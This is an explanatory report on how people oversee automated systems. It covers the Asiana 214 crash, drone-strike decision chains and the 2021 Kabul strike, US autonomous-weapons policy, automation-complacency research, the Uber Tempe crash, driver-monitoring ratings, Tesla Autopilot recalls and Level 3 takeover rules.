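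Asiana partly blamed the autothrottle's design. Boeing replied that "numerous cues" had alerted the crew to the falling speed, the wrong thrust and the low path (AINonline, 2014). Boeing was right that the information was there, and checking the airspeed would have been enough. But the crew's false belief about the autothrottle affected where they looked. Instructors and a test pilot had misunderstood the same feature, so retraining one crew could not have solved the problem.

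In its 2014 *Safety Recommendation* to Asiana, the NTSB asked for stricter callouts, supervised practice for new instructors, guidance to turn both flight directors off when not following them, and more manual flying to maintain pilots' skills. In its 2014 *Safety Recommendation* to the FAA, it asked for better 777 training and a special review of how the aircraft controls its speed. The board also wanted Boeing to develop and evaluate changes that would keep the aircraft's combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. Board members did not appear to agree fully on how far the remedies should go, according to AOPA's *The human must be the boss*.

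One of the proposals would give the pilots more time without changing the division of work. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) suggests an alert for the approach phase based on airspeed, altitude and engine response time together. On Asiana 214, such an alert could have sounded while a go-around was still possible.

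## Where the human decision sits in a drone strike

The MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, has an autopilot that holds a heading, an altitude and a speed much as an airliner's does. But a crew member has to fire its missiles, normally after a commander elsewhere has approved the strike.

### From detection to impact

A Reaper's crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, who sit side by side in a control station that may be on another continent. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons. The sensor operator points the camera and the laser that guides the missile. They seldom choose whom to attack. Intelligence analysts, often at a different base, watch the same video and compare it with informants' reports, intercepted calls and earlier footage. A military lawyer advises, and a commander with "target engagement authority" approves the strike or refuses it. Arrangements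 differ between operations, but the work usually divides roughly like this:

| Person | What they check | How they can stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Whether this is the person or vehicle in the intelligence, and who else is nearby | Report a doubt or a civilian |
| Lawyer | Whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable | Advise against it |
| Commander | All of the above, and whether the strike is worth making | Withhold or withdraw approval |
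| Pilot | The aircraft's position, the weapon's settings and the clearance to fire | Decline to fire |
| Sensor operator | Whether the camera and laser are still on the approved target | Call an abort, or move the laser after launch |

US forces first seek positive identification, which means reasonable certainty, rather than proof, that the target is lawful. If they have time, analysts may watch a house for days to learn who lives there and when children come and go.

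The team then estimates the harm to civilians. It can often reduce that harm by choosing a smaller warhead, or by waiting until a car has left a crowded street. The law of war forbids the attack if the remaining expected harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage that the attacker anticipates. This test, called proportionality, has no formula for "excessive". Whoever applies it also takes the identification of the target as given. If the man in the car is not a bomber, killing him brings no military advantage, and careful reasoning about proportionality will not reveal the mistake.

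Until the missile leaves the aircraft, anyone involved can call for an abort. With some weapons, the crew can still prevent the strike afterwards. The laser-guided Hellfire, which Reapers commonly carry, homes in on laser light reflected from the target, so the sensor operator has to hold the beam in place throughout the flight. If a child walks into view, the operator can move the beam onto empty ground, and the missile will follow it if it still has time to turn. If the flight lasts 25 seconds, the missile cannot turn far enough in the last 5, and the crew needs another 5 to notice the child, speak up and react, then the child has to appear within the first 15 seconds for the crew to divert the missile in time. A satellite-guided bomb flies to stored coordinates instead, so the crew's last chance to abort is usually before release.

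### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. US forces expected another attack within days. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a building that analysts associated with the group, and US drones followed the car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts, made several stops around the city and loaded containers of water to take home. The people watching him thought the containers might hold explosives.

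Shortly before 5 p.m., Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his family's house, a few kilometres from the airport. The commander approved the strike and the crew fired a single Hellfire missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, all civilians. Seven were children. CNN later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

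The Pentagon at first claimed to have stopped an imminent attack, and General Mark Milley, its most senior officer, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September, the *New York Times* published a reconstruction of Ahmadi's day that cast doubt on this account. A week later, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, admitted that the strike was a mistake and that Ahmadi probably had no connection with Islamic State.

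Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported on the strike that November. He found no violation of the law, including the law of war, and concluded that the people involved had believed the car was an imminent threat. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, but he thought that anyone not looking for a child could easily have missed the child in real time. He recommended giving someone on the strike team the job of questioning its conclusions, sharing information better, and reviewing how teams check for civilians. In December, the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody.

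Humans filled every role in this strike, and they had far longer to think than the crew of Asiana 214. The extra hours did not help much, because the watchers fitted each new stop and container into the theory they already had. Having several people involved did not help much either. If four people each had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a wrong target, only one wrong target in 16 would get past all of them, but the figure could be nearer one in two if all four relied on the same mistaken reading of the same video. The two Asiana pilots shared a false belief in much the same way. Said's proposal for a designated sceptic therefore makes sense, because it adds a person with a different task rather than one more person to approve the same conclusion.

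The strike shows that a human decision to fire, even after plenty of discussion, is not enough to prevent a catastrophic misidentification. It gives little evidence about whether a more autonomous weapon would have done better or worse.

### Three kinds of weapon in US policy

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. In Kabul, the missile hit the car the commander meant to hit, so the strike on the car, at least, was not an unintended engagement. The directive covers armed aircraft with remote crews, but not munitions that an operator guides by laser.

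The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What a person can do after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Depends on the weapon | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | Needed, except for certain defensive uses |
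| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Needed, except for certain non-lethal uses |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, including some that lock on to a target only after launch. The crew has to launch that kind so that, when its seeker switches on, the only things in view are likely to be the targets the operator chose. The operator therefore selects the target but may be out of the loop by the time the missile arrives.

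A specific target group is something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a general class such as every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to find and attack the tanks one by one. If they are, software has to determine which vehicles belonged to the original formation, which looks much like selecting targets.

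An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters, as an early weapon that arguably fits this definition.

The category also depends on how a military uses the machine. Anduril, an American arms company, sells drones called Altius that can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A change in operating rules could therefore move the same aircraft into a different category. The directive partly addresses this. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior review unless an exemption covers it, and commanders need fresh approval to use a weapon outside its approved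 category.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, and it does not always require one on the loop, although people often take the rule to mean that a human must approve every attack.

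A commander can instead exercise judgement when launching the weapon. Suppose the commander knows that only enemy radars are transmitting in a certain valley, and sends in a radar-hunting drone for one hour. Nobody approves the individual targets, but the commander has already judged what the drone is likely to find. The directive supports this kind of control by requiring weapons to finish their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon cannot do so, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Operators also need training, a clear view of what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

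The quality of this judgement depends on how well the commander can predict conditions in the target area. With the same software, an hour's search may be acceptable over an empty valley but not over a city. The longer the weapon searches, the more the scene can change after the last human decision.

Pentagon officials have described current practice in stronger terms than the directive uses. In June 2026 one told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The department can change this practice without breaking the directive. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, it already envisages AI that starts actions while humans monitor it.

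### The senior review

For most autonomous weapons, the directive's main safeguard is approval by very senior officials, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

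At the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, limits each engagement in time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look for a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic testing, including against enemy countermeasures. At the second, they check that tests have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or its data that could make it fail. The process starts again if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

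Three kinds of autonomous weapons are exempt, provided they target only equipment ("materiel"), such as incoming missiles, and not people. The first is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. The third is non-lethal weapons that use no physical impact or blast, such as jammers.

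The defensive exemptions exist because human approval takes time. The crew of a ship facing a dozen missiles at once may not have time to approve each interception, and shooting down a missile is much less likely to kill a civilian than shooting at a car. An operator can still stop the system if it starts firing at the wrong thing, although this may not help much in a fight that lasts seconds.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". This is worrying because people are most likely to skip necessary checks when a decision is urgent. The strike team in Kabul believed it was facing an imminent attack.

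### Flexibility or a loophole?

The directive never defines "appropriate", at least partly by choice. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. There is a good case for this flexibility. Requiring a person to approve every shot would cripple a ship's missile defences, and it would have changed nothing in Kabul, where people did approve the shot. A standard that adapts to the weapon, the surroundings and the time available could in principle be looser for missile defence and more demanding for a strike like the one in Kabul.

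Human Rights Watch, in a 2023 review with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that the directive leaves unclear what level of judgement is appropriate and who decides. The organisation prefers "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires a person to understand and be able to decide a use of force, not merely press a button. It wants to ban weapons that lack such control and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither, although an autonomous weapon that targets people would normally need senior review.

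The 2023 revision also removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is better because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the mental act of judging. The commander who sends a drone into the valley has exercised judgement, but if the drone has no radio link, nobody can stop it when a school bus arrives ten minutes later.

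Human Rights Watch's complaint about secrecy seems harder to answer than its complaint about vagueness. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson stated that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. That could mean that the department had built nothing risky enough to need one, or that it had interpreted the exemptions generously, and outsiders cannot tell which. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Courts can give meaning to a vague standard such as "reasonable care" because they publish decisions that show what it requires in particular cases. The Pentagon could do something similar by publishing summaries of its reviews with the sensitive details removed. Without them, the public cannot check whether the policy's flexibility is sensible.

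The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch notes that this excludes the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by late November, though it may have issued one without releasing it, so the 2023 text remains the latest public guide. The memorandum calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, which leaves open whether the new version will keep the senior review in its present form.

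The Pentagon has been reorganising to use more autonomous systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to plan for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports, and argued that the company's restrictions could make military operations fail. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A San Francisco judge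 struck down one designation in August, but a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. By 18 November the government was urging the full court to reject Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

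The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found reasons to doubt that the Pentagon has enough people to carry out whatever the revised directive requires. Its report of 14 October 2026 covered 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

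Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, so departing from them does not in itself break Directive 3000.09. But the uncertainty about monitoring matters because the directive's second review requires a monitoring plan.

The office that helps teach staff about the guidelines was allowed to employ ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees this work. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

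## Why people watch automation badly, and how they are made to watch

The driver of a Level 2 car and the monitoring pilot of an airliner spend long periods watching a machine that usually works correctly. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at this kind of watching. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that improving the machine can make the job of watching it harder.

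### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about plants that run continuous industrial processes. It starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually include dealing with the automation's failures. They therefore get the hardest cases but much less practice than people who run the plant by hand.

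Operators' manual skill fades first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has spent months only watching may be a novice again. They have to take over just when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. If the process then starts to swing, it is hard to tell whether the plant or the operator is causing it.

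Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A person who must take over in a hurry has to act without that picture.

Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

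Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a brake starts to drag on a car under cruise control, the controller opens the throttle a little further to keep the speed at 110 km/h. A driver working the pedal might have felt that the car needed more power, but one watching the speedometer sees nothing wrong until the brake overheats.

Bainbridge suggested regular spells of manual control, simulator practice and better alarms. She thought the response to a failure that develops within seconds had to be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her last irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

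### What the experiments found

The half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. His volunteers watched a pointer on a blank dial jump one step every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour watch. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

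Performance in Mackworth's experiment dropped early and then levelled off, with people still catching nearly three signals in four, so "impossible" is too strong a description of his results. But his signals came about every two and a half minutes, while a driver might wait months for a dangerous failure.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. The participants, who were not pilots, steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults. They were supposed to catch the faults that the system sometimes missed. The group whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the missed faults, while the group whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82 percent. In a further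 experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the engine system caught nearly all the missed faults.

This is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has usually worked. It isn't necessarily lazy, since an operator with three tasks and one reliable automated aid has good reason to check the aid least, and this does harm only when the aid fails. The experiment also suggests making the machine less consistent as a remedy, but Bainbridge had already warned against adding artificial failures because operators would stop trusting the system.

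Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that as automation increased, people generally performed better with less effort while it worked, but performed worse when it failed. The harm was greatest once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Drivers think more about the roads when a satellite navigation system shows them three routes than when it only gives turn instructions.

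Automation failed far more often in these experiments than it does in production cars or airliners. The experiments are good evidence that people are worse at catching failures when more is automated. But they can't show whether that loss outweighs the benefit when the automation works, because that depends on how rare and how serious failures are in real use.

### Which pilot skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested Bainbridge's claims about skill by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varying how much automation they could use. Even pilots who said they seldom practised had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. The pilots' thinking skills had declined more, and they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working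 out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots often did worse on these tasks if they let their minds wander while the automation was flying.

After the Asiana crash, the NTSB gave the usual advice to let pilots fly by hand more often. Hand-flying with the map and flight director on mostly exercises the skills that last best, so pilots would need to practice without those aids to exercise the ones that fade. Sixteen pilots is a small group, though. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on experience of manual control that their successors would never have. Casner and colleagues could not test that, because all their pilots had once learned the skills.

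### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

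The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The operator had just looked down. The software classified the woman at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car still travelling at 39 mph.

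An attentive driver would have had time to stop. At 72 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 55 metres. Such a driver could have taken another two and a half seconds to work out what the woman was doing and still have stopped in time.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved her too, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

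The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Investigators ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber could fire operators for using a phone at the wheel, and a camera filmed her, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also removed the second operator from each car.

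Complacency explains this crash better than Mackworth's decline over a long watch, because the operator was looking away for extended periods throughout the trip. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Afterwards Uber put the second operator back, kept the Volvo's emergency braking available and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### How a car watches its driver

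Many Level 2 cars now also monitor their drivers in real time. This creates another feedback loop, in which the car measures the driver and raises an alarm when the reading suggests inattention. No sensor in a car measures attention directly, so carmakers rely on indirect signs of it.

| What the car measures | What it can miss | What can cause a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Twisting force on the steering wheel | A driver who nudges the wheel now and then, or hangs a weight on it | A hand resting lightly on the wheel |
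| Touch on the wheel | A driver with one hand on the wheel and both eyes on a phone | Hands just off the wheel, ready to grab it |
| Direction of the head | Eyes pointing down while the head faces forward | A look over the shoulder before changing lanes |
| Direction of the eyes | A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else | A glance at a mirror |

What happens after the sensor reports a problem matters as much. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) sets out a sequence that a car must follow to earn full marks, counting from the moment the driver disengages:

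- Within 10 seconds, the car gives two kinds of alert at once, such as a sound and a message.
- Within 20 seconds, it adds a third kind, such as a tug on the seat belt, or starts to slow down.
- By 35 seconds, it must be slowing down. It also calls for help.
- Once the driver has taken control, it locks the automation for the rest of the drive.

The lockout has to wait because cutting off the steering while nobody is watching the road would be worse than leaving it on.

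Drivers learn to get around such a sequence of warnings. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Level 2 system, Autopilot, at the time monitored drivers only by the force they applied to the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. For about half of these warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

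From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could go without responding and how small a response was enough. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing something else or with both hands off the wheel. Sixteen warnings escalated to a lockout, 12 of them set off by one person. Autopilot's monitoring kept drivers nudging the wheel but did not keep them attentive.

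IIHS tries to cheat the systems in much the same way. Its engineers cover the camera with black foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel and have the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable one was Lexus's Teammate, which sounded an alert after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16.

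None of the 14 systems passed every monitoring test, though Ford's came close. BMW's did not react when the engineers covered the camera or the driver's face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera. Only General Motors' Super Cruise had all three emergency steps (the slowdown, the call for help and the lockout). But at least one system did well in each category, so IIHS concluded that the fixes already existed and that some needed only a software update.

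A system could monitor the driver perfectly and still get a poor rating from IIHS, which adds up penalty points and rates a system poor if it has more than 49. The worst result for driver monitoring adds 30 points, while the worst for "safety features", such as not starting if the driver isn't wearing a seat belt, adds 50.

### The Autopilot recall

In August 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 of these crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people.

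For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 cases and at least 10 seconds in 19. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where they could examine the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had been meeting Autopilot's requirements for showing they were engaged.

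A review of crashes cannot show how often drivers looked up in time to avoid one, or whether cars using Autopilot crash more than other cars. NHTSA avoided relying on a simple comparison of crash counts because Tesla's data were incomplete and most other carmakers collected theirs differently. It did compare the designs, and found Tesla unusual in combining weak driver monitoring with few limits on how drivers could use the system.

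In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, almost all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, for a software update. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati.

Four months later the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The agency also tested updated cars with the cabin camera obscured and could find no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the number of cars with the update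 at 2,007,492, nearly 99 percent of the total. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't show whether drivers pay more attention.

Tesla also sells a more capable system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is still Level 2. In 2025 NHTSA learned of in-car messages that appeared to invite drowsy drivers to switch it on. Tanya Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defects office, wrote to Tesla that this could encourage people to rely on FSD when they were unfit to supervise it. She asked how the messages fitted with the owner's manuals, which require drivers to stay attentive with their hands on the wheel. She also asked about Tesla's public statements in August that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that the car would give fewer reminders to pay attention.

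The messages have some merit, because a driver who is nodding off in the fast lane may be safer with the car steering, at least until the next exit. But a Level 2 system depends on its driver to catch its mistakes, and a sleepy driver is the least likely to catch them. The messages could also persuade people to keep going when they would otherwise have stopped. A message to pull over, with FSD helping only as far as a safe place, would keep most of the benefit.

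NHTSA has since advanced a separate FSD investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*. The investigation concerns poor visibility and the system's warnings.

### Whether better monitoring is enough

Good cameras should help catch inattention that Autopilot's crude steering sensor missed. A camera that tracks the eyes would catch a driver who nudges the wheel while reading a phone. Alerts also change what drivers do, and in the Tesla study drivers responded to them in about three seconds on average.

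Drivers may accept cameras more readily than carmakers fear. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), a survey of nearly 3,500 people whose cars had camera monitoring, 87 percent said they kept it on for most or all drives, and 64 percent of those who used it thought it made them safer. Most reported what they considered false alarms, though some of these came when they looked away to adjust the radio. The few who had switched the system off complained that its alerts were annoying and too frequent. This was a survey of opinions. Subaru's system also works whether or not any automation is on, so most of these owners were probably steering for themselves while it monitored them.

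Evidence from partial automation is less encouraging. In a second study that IIHS reported in 2024, 29 people each drove a Volvo with lane centring for four weeks, some before the carmaker updated its attention reminders and some after. Every group was distracted more with the system on than off, and the group with the updated reminders was distracted for more than 30 percent of the time it used the system. The groups differed in other ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the update, but it does show that a great deal of distraction can remain with the updated reminders.

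Alerts can also come too late. In 90 of the 109 Tesla crashes with good data, the hazard was visible for less than 10 seconds. A driver who looked down just as it appeared could have crashed before a car meeting IIHS's 10-second standard gave any alert. Uber's operator looked down for only about five seconds the last time, and still looked up too late. A system that added up her glances over several minutes might have caught the pattern, but one that timed each glance separately would have missed that last one. Shorter limits would catch more of these glances but cause more false alarms, and a driver who finds the alarms unbearable may switch off the monitoring, if the car allows it, or the automation.

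Cameras also can't detect what a driver is thinking. Casner's pilots did worse when their minds had wandered, and the Asiana crew could see a display that showed the wrong mode. Giving drivers a little more to do may help by keeping them involved. Cooperative steering, for example, lets the driver adjust the car's path without switching the system off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars worked this way were less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in nerve-racking situations.

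Most research on distraction covers early Level 2 systems, often used by people new to them. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a larger project with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. The project uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, to compare their behaviour when the automation is on with their behaviour when it is available but off. The researchers plan to examine how distraction and drowsiness contribute to crashes and near misses, which neither the Subaru survey nor the two IIHS driving studies measured. They also want to know whether people switch the automation on because they are already sleepy or about to pick up a phone. If so, some of the inattention that researchers blame on the automation was there before the driver turned it on.

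## Handing control back to the human in time

A Level 3 car lets its driver stop watching the road. When it reaches a limit of what it can handle, it has to return control to a driver who may be watching a film.

### From the warning to a stable car

If the lane markings disappear while a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h, the car has to detect the problem and warn the driver. A driver who is using a phone then has to look up, work out what is happening, choose between steering and braking, put the phone down and get hands and feet back to the controls before acting. The action also has to work, and a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still swerve into the next lane.

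Takeover time is the time from the request to take control, or from the event that requires it, to the person's first effective action. Many researchers count turning the wheel 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down as effective. The measure excludes any delay before the warning and whether the driver then keeps the car in its lane.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds. In the few studies that compared types of warning, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a light alone. People were about a second faster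 the second time they took over. A real driver may not have had to take over for months, so experiments that repeat the task probably make people look quicker than they would be on the road.

Drivers also took longer to take back control when they were given more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody had reason to hurry. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats, as careful drivers should. Some drivers who had to respond quickly braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short time can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low average as a design goal.

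Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) examined non-emergency handovers, such as a planned motorway exit. The 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car would travel 59 metres in the shortest time and 804 metres in the longest. Drivers doing another task were slower and more variable. The results show that an average can describe a group of drivers badly, though they don't show that anyone needs 25 seconds in an emergency.

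The slowest drivers matter most because a handover fails only when someone runs out of time. If a car allows 10 seconds and every driver takes 4, no handover fails. If 99 drivers in 100 take 2.5 seconds and the last takes 20, the average falls to about 2.7 seconds, yet one handover in 100 fails. Published averages can leave out this group altogether because they exclude simulator participants who never responded, and on a motorway such drivers could be asleep.

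### What the car must do if nobody responds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international rule under which many countries approve Level 3 cars for motorways, doesn't assume that the driver will respond. It sets out a sequence that starts with a "transition demand", the request to take over:

- At the start, the car shows a visual warning along with a sound or a vibration. It turns off any film or game on its own screens and keeps driving.
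- Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or a similar physical cue if it is still moving.
- After at least 10 seconds without a takeover, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It turns on the hazard lights and brings itself to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

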